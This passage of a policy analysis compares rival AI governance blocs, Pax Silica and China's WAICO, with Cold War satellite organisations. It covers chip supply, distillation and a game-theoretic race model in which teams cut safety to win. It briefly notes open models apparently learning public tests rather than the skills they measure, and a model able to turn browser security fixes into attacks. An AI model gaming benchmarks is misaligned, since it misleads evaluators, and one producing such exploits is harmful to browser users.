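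### Pax Silica

Members of Pax Silica sign a non-binding declaration on supplies of AI models, semiconductors and critical minerals. *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that members gain access to shared investments in AI projects, and that the framework encourages joint projects and coordinated export controls. About two dozen countries, including Japan, Australia and South Korea, had joined by August 2026.

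This is much looser than Intelsat's joint ownership and weighted voting. A closer Cold War parallel may be CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies agreed on what not to sell to the Soviet bloc.

At an event at the US Institute of Peace in June 2026, the United States announced new initiatives to expand Pax Silica, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026). That month it also issued an "AI Opportunity Statement", which 35 countries signed. The signatories agreed symbolically on a "common purpose" and a "shared vision" with the United States, a lesser commitment than Pax Silica membership.

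In mid-November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity: the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They want to prevent the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. The declaration provides for five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

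The sums are small. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and questions how governments will finance and monitor them. Allowing for inflation, the proposed fund is about an eighth of what COMSAT alone raised in 1964 to build satellites.

The ten signatories include only five of the nine countries that Forethought proposed as founders of a joint AI project. Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the Netherlands, where the chip-equipment maker ASML is based, did not sign. India signed, although Forethought had left it out. The ten countries have about a quarter of the world's people, or about 8 per cent without India.

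Pax Silica has also met opposition in the Philippines, where tens of thousands of people protested against a proposed hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). That is about 16 square kilometres if the comparison is with American football fields.

### The draft letter to partners

On 14 August 2026 Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that had signed the AI Opportunity Statement. The draft does not name China, but Stanciuc explains that it warns countries against belonging to both China's framework and Pax Silica. It says that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and describes signing the Pax Silica Declaration as "not merely a membership subscription, but a commitment".

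Kazakhstan apparently prompted the letter. It joined Pax Silica in June, becoming its first Central Asian member, and signed China's WAICO agreement in July. In August it was the only country known to have joined both. American officials had particular reason to worry about Kazakhstan because it also has large reserves of minerals needed for advanced chips, and China had already restricted mineral exports in its tariff dispute with the United States.

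Washington has a stronger practical reason to object to dual membership than Intelsat or Intersputnik had. When Algeria leased a channel on an Intelsat satellite, it could not pass the satellite on to Moscow, but a country that imports advanced chips can re-export them to China. That risk is a reason to control chips, but it is a weaker reason for a country not to attend WAICO's meetings or send engineers to its courses. Kazakhstan could accept strict American controls on chips and still do both.

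It is unclear whether the United States ever sent the letter, or how governments responded if it did. Reuters could not determine when it would be sent or whether the wording would change, and the State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents".

Later events show little about the letter's effect. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration, but neither did most other members of Pax Silica. WAICO gained few signatories after August, but most of the governments that wanted to join early had probably signed by then.

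### WAICO from proposal to ratification

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The plan included training, research partnerships and sharing open-source models, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders in South Korea that November. In June 2026 the Chinese government said at a press conference that it was speeding up preparations, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

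Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists the 37 countries in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. It counts 16 in Asia, including Russia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. The 37 include large developing countries such as Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but no member of the European Union or the G7.

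SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the 37 countries cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. The population figure seems high, since the 37 have about 3.3 billion people, or two-fifths of the world total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to ratify, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Russia's government followed with a decree published on 18 November. Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed it and told the foreign ministry to notify China, according to the Russian news site Vesti. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so if the Russian decree counts as one, the agreement needed at most one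 more.

### WAICO's rules

Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed the agreement article by article. The aims in Article 2 include narrowing the gap in access to AI, addressing AI's risks and creating an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for its development. Soviet delegates appealed to the same principle of non-discrimination when they criticised the plan for Intelsat in 1964.

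Article 3 limits the organisation to civilian AI. Under the article, the organisation is to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, help countries build their own skills, coordinate strategies, rules and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. None of this requires members to pool their computing power or train a model together.

WAICO has two main bodies, a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council elects its chair, taking fair geographical spread into account. It can also set up subsidiary bodies. Any state can apply to join WAICO, but the Council must approve its application.

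Under Article 7, the quorum for a Council meeting is two-thirds of the members. The members first seek consensus, and if they fail, a decision needs two-thirds of those present and voting. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20 (two-thirds is 19.3). If all 20 voted, a decision would need 14 votes (two-thirds is 13.3). Magliveras puts the figure at 13, but that would be enough only if at least one of the 20 abstained, assuming that abstentions do not count as votes.

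Fourteen is less than half of 29. Intersputnik's 1971 treaty required the votes of two-thirds of all members, not just of those attending, so a decision in an organisation of that size would have needed 20 votes. The table, which assumes that nobody abstains, gives the figures for different numbers of WAICO members.

| WAICO members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if everyone attends |
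|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

If all 38 founding members joined and voted, China could not control the Council alone, since it would need the votes of 25 other members to pass a decision and 12 to block one. But poor attendance would make decisions easier to pass, giving an advantage to governments that could afford to send delegates to every meeting.

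Three ratifications is a low threshold for an organisation with 38 founding members. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start with only three members, that two would then make a quorum and that one vote could carry a decision. A single vote would again be enough only if the other member present abstained, because two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two.

If China and Russia were two of the first three members, they could outvote the third, since two votes out of three would meet the two-thirds threshold. The Council still has to settle its rules of procedure and financial regulations, so the earliest members could write these before most signatories had a seat. Later members could change the rules with enough votes. China also has a reason not to rush them through, since it presents WAICO as an organisation for the developing world.

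WAICO's Council will set each country's annual contribution using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten classes, plus an extra one for the least developed countries. The Council may also consider a country's wealth and level of development. WAICO can also earn money from cooperative projects and, with the Council's approval, accept contributions from outside governments, companies and individuals. These contributions must not distort its purposes, but a rich technology company could still become an important donor.

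To leave, a member must give at least a year's notice and settle its debts. The process is slightly quicker than under Intersputnik's founding treaty.

### WAICO and Intersputnik compared

| | Intersputnik, 1971 | WAICO, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Running a satellite communications system | Cooperation on AI training, access, standards and governance |
| Seat | Moscow | Shanghai |
| Basis of votes | One state, one vote | One state, one vote |
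| Majority if members disagree | Two-thirds of all members | Two-thirds of members voting, with a quorum |
| Main supplier | The Soviet Union | Probably China |
| Founding members | 9 | 38 |
| Ratifications required | 6 | 3 |
| Admission of new members | Board takes note | Council approves |
| Basis of contributions | Use of the system | Postal union classes |

The clearest similarity between Intersputnik and WAICO is that a great power offered equal votes in an organisation based on its own territory. Both offers contrast with American practice, although Pax Silica, unlike Intelsat, has no weighted votes. Oddly, WAICO has more control over who joins than Intersputnik did.

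The organisations differ most in purpose. Intersputnik's members needed it for a particular service, and their engineers could tell whether a television signal had arrived. WAICO's success will be harder to judge, because a government could sign the agreement, send people to a few courses and gain very little, yet still count as a member.

This also makes it hard to compare their growth. WAICO gathered 38 founding members in less than four months, far faster than Intersputnik ever grew. But using Intersputnik required an expensive earth station, whereas signing the WAICO agreement commits a government to little more than a contribution that the Council has not yet set.

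China is also in a weaker position as a supplier than the Soviet Union was. The Soviet Union could end a service by withdrawing a satellite, but China, the strongest AI developer in WAICO, cannot take back an open model that others have already downloaded. A member with suitable computers could keep running the model without China's permission, though it would still depend on China for newer versions and perhaps for chips and technical help.

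Eleven of the 37 countries on SESEC's WAICO list are also members of Intersputnik: Belarus, Cambodia, Cuba, Georgia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Vietnam. All of them either belonged to the Soviet Union or had governments allied with it. But only two of Intersputnik's nine founders, Russia and Cuba, are on the list. Mongolia and the East European founders are not.

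WAICO is therefore more than a revival of the old Soviet network. Most of its members never joined Intersputnik, and some of the largest, such as Brazil and Indonesia, joined Intelsat instead. Russia, which inherited the leading place in Intersputnik, is a junior partner in WAICO, which China created. Membership of Intersputnik also does not determine which side a country takes. India and Kazakhstan both belong to it, but India signed the San Francisco Declaration, and Kazakhstan belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica.

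### China's aims and the doubts about them

Xi told the Shanghai conference on 17 July that WAICO answered a call from the Global South, or the world's developing countries. Chinese officials say WAICO will help these countries share in AI's benefits and make AI a public good. Guterres welcomed WAICO at the same event, calling it a "natural development" of an AI governance initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He added that every nation needed "a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

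Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading international institution. He had taken his country into Pax Silica the month before, so he evidently saw no conflict between the two.

SESEC notes that most of WAICO's members have limited technical capabilities. It leaves open whether the organisation will represent many views or simply spread Chinese standards. It also compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. CIA analysts had a similar doubt about Intersputnik's equal votes.

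Such influence would most likely come through standards. Suppose the Council is choosing a technical standard for testing AI models. Each member has one vote, but a small country with no AI industry would struggle to write an alternative to a Chinese draft. It could ask for changes or vote against the draft, and 13 countries could block it if all 38 voted. This gives members some protection, but only if they have the expertise to know when to object.

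Magliveras also thinks WAICO could influence the United Nations. If WAICO agreed on binding principles for AI, the UN would find it hard to ignore them in its discussions. This is still speculative, because the agreement had not taken effect when China ratified it in November 2026. Most of the members also have different interests and political systems, which could make it hard to agree on binding rules.

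*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, criticizes Pax Silica, calling the ten signatories an exclusive "small circle". It argues that AI depends on shared software, hardware from many countries and varied markets, so excluding China will raise costs and deprive Western companies of customers.

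The argument about costs is reasonable, since both sides would have to duplicate parts of the supply chain. But China has used its control of critical minerals to put pressure on the United States. Pax Silica is partly a response to that pressure, and open cooperation in WAICO would not by itself stop China from applying it again.

### The Shenzhen summit

China hosted the leaders' summit of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies that includes the United States and Russia, in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. In the weeks around the summit, these governments strengthened separate AI groupings. China ratified the WAICO agreement twelve days before the summit opened, and the United States and its nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration only days before the opening. Russia published its acceptance of the WAICO agreement on the opening day, according to the Russian state news agency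 Sputnik.

On 9 November, commenting on China's ratification, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China hoped more countries would join WAICO, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Russia instead emphasised its partnership with China. Its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, had already described AI as a further area of cooperation between the two countries.

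## Whether a rival AI project would stay small

Most of the conditions that held Intersputnik back do not apply to China, so Intersputnik's small size does not show that a Chinese AI project outside a joint one would stay small too. The main exception is the supply of advanced chips, where China is much worse placed than the Soviet Union was with rockets.

| Condition | Soviet Union, around 1971 | China, late 2026 |
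|---|---|---|
| Technical gap | Five years or more in geostationary satellites | Roughly three to ten months, depending on the test |
| Home market | State television and domestic calls | Hundreds of millions of users, few of whom pay |
| Scarce input | Built its own rockets | Relies heavily on foreign chips and memory, some of them smuggled |
| Pull of the larger network | Strong, because Intelsat reached far more countries | Weak for users, stronger for chip software |
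| Copying | Slow, because every satellite needed building and launching | Fast, through published research and rivals' model outputs |

### The technical gap

Intersputnik's satellites reached most of the world about eleven years after Intelsat's, but China's AI companies are months behind their American rivals. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag for models whose weights anyone can download. For each model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model scored as high on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top-scoring model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

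A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the next release. It was 64 days on 4 November, when Moonshot published the model's weights. It would have been 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

Open-weight models do worse on other measures. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some open models may therefore have learned the public tests better than the skills those tests are meant to measure. Agent Arena, which ranks models by their performance in real users' sessions, placed Kimi K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models but only 13th overall, according to 问舟's *月之暗面 2.8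 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (2026).

These figures compare models that the public can use. As Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the American lead could be larger than the figures show. A few months also matter more in AI than they did in satellites. Still, none of the figures shows a gap close to five or eleven years.

### The home market

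Soviet demand for satellites was mostly for television and calls within the Soviet Union, which justified a national network but did little to support an international one. China's AI developers have far more domestic demand to build on. ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, has about 380 million monthly users, according to 张's article on Epoch AI's research into Chinese AI revenue, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*.

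Few of these users pay. At MiniMax, another Chinese developer, about 6 per cent of app users paid in the first nine months of 2025, and the apps' gross margin was under 5 per cent. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that seven leading Chinese developers together earn about $10.7 billion a year, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn (reported in Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一*, 2026).

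Investment depends less on customers, because a government that thinks its security is at stake can pay for a project that loses money, as Moscow did with its satellites. China's home market makes that easier, though it does not give China the means to match American spending. Rhodium expects Chinese companies to spend about $139 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, and puts American spending on data centres at about $800 billion. State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. The spending is already a strain on companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had a combined free cash flow of minus 16 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 billion a year earlier.

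### Rockets then, chips now

The Soviet Union could launch its own satellites, while Intelsat's European members had to ask the United States for launches. In AI, China is closer to the Europeans' position. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

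Chinese factories will not close that gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output would match the computing power of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022, while Nvidia's would match 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

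The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. If Huawei used only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

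Chinese companies also get American chips through smuggling. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records give this some support, as China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

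Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them remotely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes these chips in its estimate of China's supply, about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict this remote use. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reports that data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users, and that chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences. Indonesia and Brazil are signatories of WAICO.

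Of the five conditions, this one gives the strongest reason to expect a Chinese project to stay behind. American launch terms helped France win support for Ariane, and chip controls give China a similar motive to build its own chip industry. But if Epoch is right about 2030, that industry could mature too late to matter for the first AGI.

### The pull of the larger network

A telephone network becomes more useful as it reaches more people, which put the smaller Intersputnik at a serious disadvantage. But a language model answers a question equally well however many other people use it, and a government that chose a Chinese model would not lose contact with anyone.

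Developers have been willing to switch to Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, the Chinese share of traffic rose from about 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg figures quoted in Evli's *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*. That share overstates the popularity of Chinese models, since most Claude users do not go through OpenRouter. But its rise does show that a project can find foreign users without first building a network of member states.

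Making those users pay is harder. The Chinese developer Zhipu released the weights of its GLM 5.3 Flash model on 26 August 2026, and by mid-September 26 other companies were selling access to it. Zhipu's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent in twenty days, 张 reports, even though use of the model grew. A rival AI project could therefore have wide influence but a small income, whereas Intersputnik had little of either.

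Chips have a stronger network effect than models do. Programmers have spent years writing tools for Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's alternative is far less mature. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* reports that ByteDance was still recruiting engineers to get more out of Nvidia chips with CUDA. Governments could also create a network effect by law. Forethought's proposed trade ban would make staying outside far more costly than the technology does.

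### Copying

An AI model's answers can help train another model, a practice known as distillation, whereas a drawing of an Intelsat satellite would not have put one in orbit. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did this in 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had another OpenAI model translate them. They then used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train one of Alibaba's models.

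In July 2026 American officials told Chinese regulators in Chengdu that some distillation could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and made no firm commitments. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

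Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) supports a position between the two. It tentatively concludes that a company with a tenth of its rivals' computing power could make that power go several times further by copying their models through distillation, but probably not ten times further. If it went three times as far, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to a little over threefold. Smaller models also learn less from distillation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scores 71.5 per cent on a test of advanced science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 per cent.

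Recent events have tested the American view, though not conclusively. DoNews' *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, an opinion column, describes two quiet months for Chinese developers after American companies strengthened their defences against distillation. Some observers concluded that Chinese progress had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it made by training an earlier model, K3, with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. This suggests that Moonshot has skills of its own, but K3 could have learned from American models.

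A company that learns from a rival's model must wait for the rival to release it, so copying is more useful for keeping up with a leader than for taking the lead. A joint project could slow copiers by keeping its best models private. But under Forethought's plan, countries that give up frontier training would get cheap access, and some of that access could leak to a country that is still training frontier models.

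### Why size may be the wrong measure

A Chinese project might still stay small, mainly for lack of chips, but that would not make it safe to ignore, because even a small AI project can do harm far beyond its own users. Intersputnik's small network endangered nobody, and its failure would only have interrupted some television programmes.

One danger is misuse, which does not require a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacker only has to act before people update their browsers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

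Nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them, and users can remove built-in restrictions. Size gives some protection, since Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed, making it far too large for a home computer to run. A company, a government or a well-funded criminal group could still rent computers powerful enough to run it.

A trailing project may also take risks to catch up. Forethought worries that countries outside the joint project might neglect safety or steal the weights of the project's model. If a project lost control of a very capable system, its market share would make little difference. Being a few months behind would not remove the risk either. With a four-month lag, a dangerous ability that appeared in an American model in January would appear in a Chinese one in May.

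### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out a simple model of this second danger in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus the team's safety level, so a winner that took no precautions would be certain to cause one.

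A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams, so a team with enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.8. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the follower could win by going just below 0.3. Winning would be worth about 0.3 to the follower and losing only 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.1, so it would cut its safety and win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety level to 0.25. The follower would then have to go down to 0.05 to win, which is worth the same to it as losing (0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05). The leader can stop there, but the chance of a disaster is now 75 per cent.

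In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

Leaving out a great power might increase the lead, through chip controls, but it might also increase the enmity. If the lead grew from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity doubled from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance of a disaster would rise from 50 to 62.5 per cent. The most dangerous rival in this model is a hostile one close behind, which describes China in 2026 better than it describes the Soviet Union in 1971.

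In the model, more teams can also mean more danger. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.8 and nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Two teams would then choose a safety level of about 0.63, and three would choose 0.42. More surprisingly, letting the two teams see each other's capability would raise the average chance of a disaster from about 38 to 59 per cent, because teams that can see they are close take bigger risks.

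These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one prize and that safety only slows a team down. In practice, customers may prefer a reliable product, and American companies have repeatedly overtaken one another without the race ending. The results also assume that teams cannot make agreements. This matters for the result about information, because inspections that reveal a rival's capability might be dangerous on their own but necessary for a treaty that stops the race.

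Other researchers have questioned how generally such reasoning applies. In *To Regulate or Not*, The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Francisco Santos and Tom Lenaerts (2020) modelled a race over many rounds. They found that if a team could win quickly, those that ignored safety won at society's expense, but in a long race some risk-taking could leave society better off. Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race could itself encourage governments and companies to cut corners. The model is more useful for showing what raises or lowers risk than for estimating it.

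### The excluded power's choice

An excluded power has three main options: join the project on the terms offered, build its own AI, or agree not to train frontier models in return for benefits. The payoffs below are invented for illustration. They range from 0, for a country at the mercy of its rivals, to 100, for one that leads in AGI, and include the costs of each option.

Suppose the excluded government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the founders will keep their promises once they have AGI. Joining is worth 70 if they do and 10 if they do not, an average of 40. Abstaining is worth 50 if they do and 0 if they do not, an average of 25. If the government builds alone, the result does not depend on those promises. It has a 30 per cent chance of keeping up, worth 100, and a 70 per cent chance of falling behind, worth 20. The average is 44, the highest of the three, so the government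 builds alone.

| Change in terms | Join | Build alone | Abstain | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 44 | 25 | Build alone |
| Larger share for the new member (70 becomes 75) | 42.5 | 44 | 25 | Build alone |
| Better benefits for abstaining (50 becomes 70) | 40 | 44 | 35 | Build alone |
| Safeguards against broken promises (10 becomes 30) | 50 | 44 | 25 | Join |
| Tighter chip controls (30% becomes 20%) | 40 | 36 | 25 | Join |
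| Tighter chip controls, and trust falls to 40% | 34 | 36 | 20 | Build alone |

With these numbers, a somewhat larger share of the profits or votes is not enough, but safeguards are enough if they raise the value of joining and then being betrayed from 10 to more than 18. These safeguards could include the kill switches and encrypted weights that Forethought reserves for founders. A larger share seems to have helped bring Moscow into Inmarsat, but Moscow had less to fear there because the other members could not have used ship-to-shore calls to dominate it.

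Tighter chip controls also lead the government to join, because they make building alone less promising. But if the controls also convince it that the founders are hostile, it goes back to building alone. The thresholds depend on the payoffs. A government that was very confident in its own programme might refuse any terms, while one that feared a disaster more than an American victory might accept worse terms.

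### The case for two projects

A rival project could be a safeguard as well as a problem, because a single project that controlled AGI could deny it to any country, set whatever conditions it liked or fall under the control of one government. Forethought prefers an international project but lists concentration of power, abuse of power and less innovation as its drawbacks compared with regulated private companies.

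A second project would give other countries another source of AI models. A government that lost access to American models could already run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own machines, if it had enough of them. Each side would also have a reason to look for and publish flaws in the other's models. The two systems would be less likely to fail in the same way, as with the two satellite links of the Moscow–Washington hotline. Distillation weakens this last advantage, because a model trained on its rival's answers may pick up the same faults.

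The race model cannot settle the question because it leaves out the harm a monopoly could do by abusing its power. In the model, a team with no rivals takes every precaution, so a second team can only add danger. But suppose a single project had a 10 per cent chance of ending in tyranny, and a rival would halve that chance. Two projects would then be better only if racing raised the chance of an equally bad disaster by less than about five percentage points.

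A rival also has to be strong enough to act as a check. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. If AI began to speed up its own development, a lead that large could quickly make the weaker project irrelevant. Even two equal projects would not necessarily protect people from their own governments. The alternative is to build checks into a single project, as Forethought tries to do, but that avoids a race only if nobody outside it can start one.

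### Allies as rivals

The next serious rival might come from inside the joint project, as Intelsat's did. Washington could provoke its partners over chips as it once did over satellite launches. According to Tang, members of Congress have proposed forcing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers.

By Epoch's figures, about 18 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to countries other than the United States and China, which is more than China received. The allies could not use all of it for their own project, because it is spread over many countries and some of it probably belongs to the five American companies that owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But the allies have chip-making equipment that both great powers need. Forethought suggests they could buy as many chips as possible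 and promise to use them only in an international project.

An allied project would not have to start from almost nothing, as Europe did with satellites. It could begin with an open-weight model a few months behind the frontier, although licences may limit this. Moonshot's licence for K3, for example, requires a separate agreement from businesses that sell access to the model and have revenue of more than $20 million a year.

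An allied rival would probably be less dangerous than a hostile one, since teams in the race model take fewer risks when enmity is lower. France and West Germany stayed in Intelsat while they built Symphonie, and an ally with its own AI project might likewise keep sharing safety research with the United States. It might also sell its models to countries that Washington wanted to exclude.
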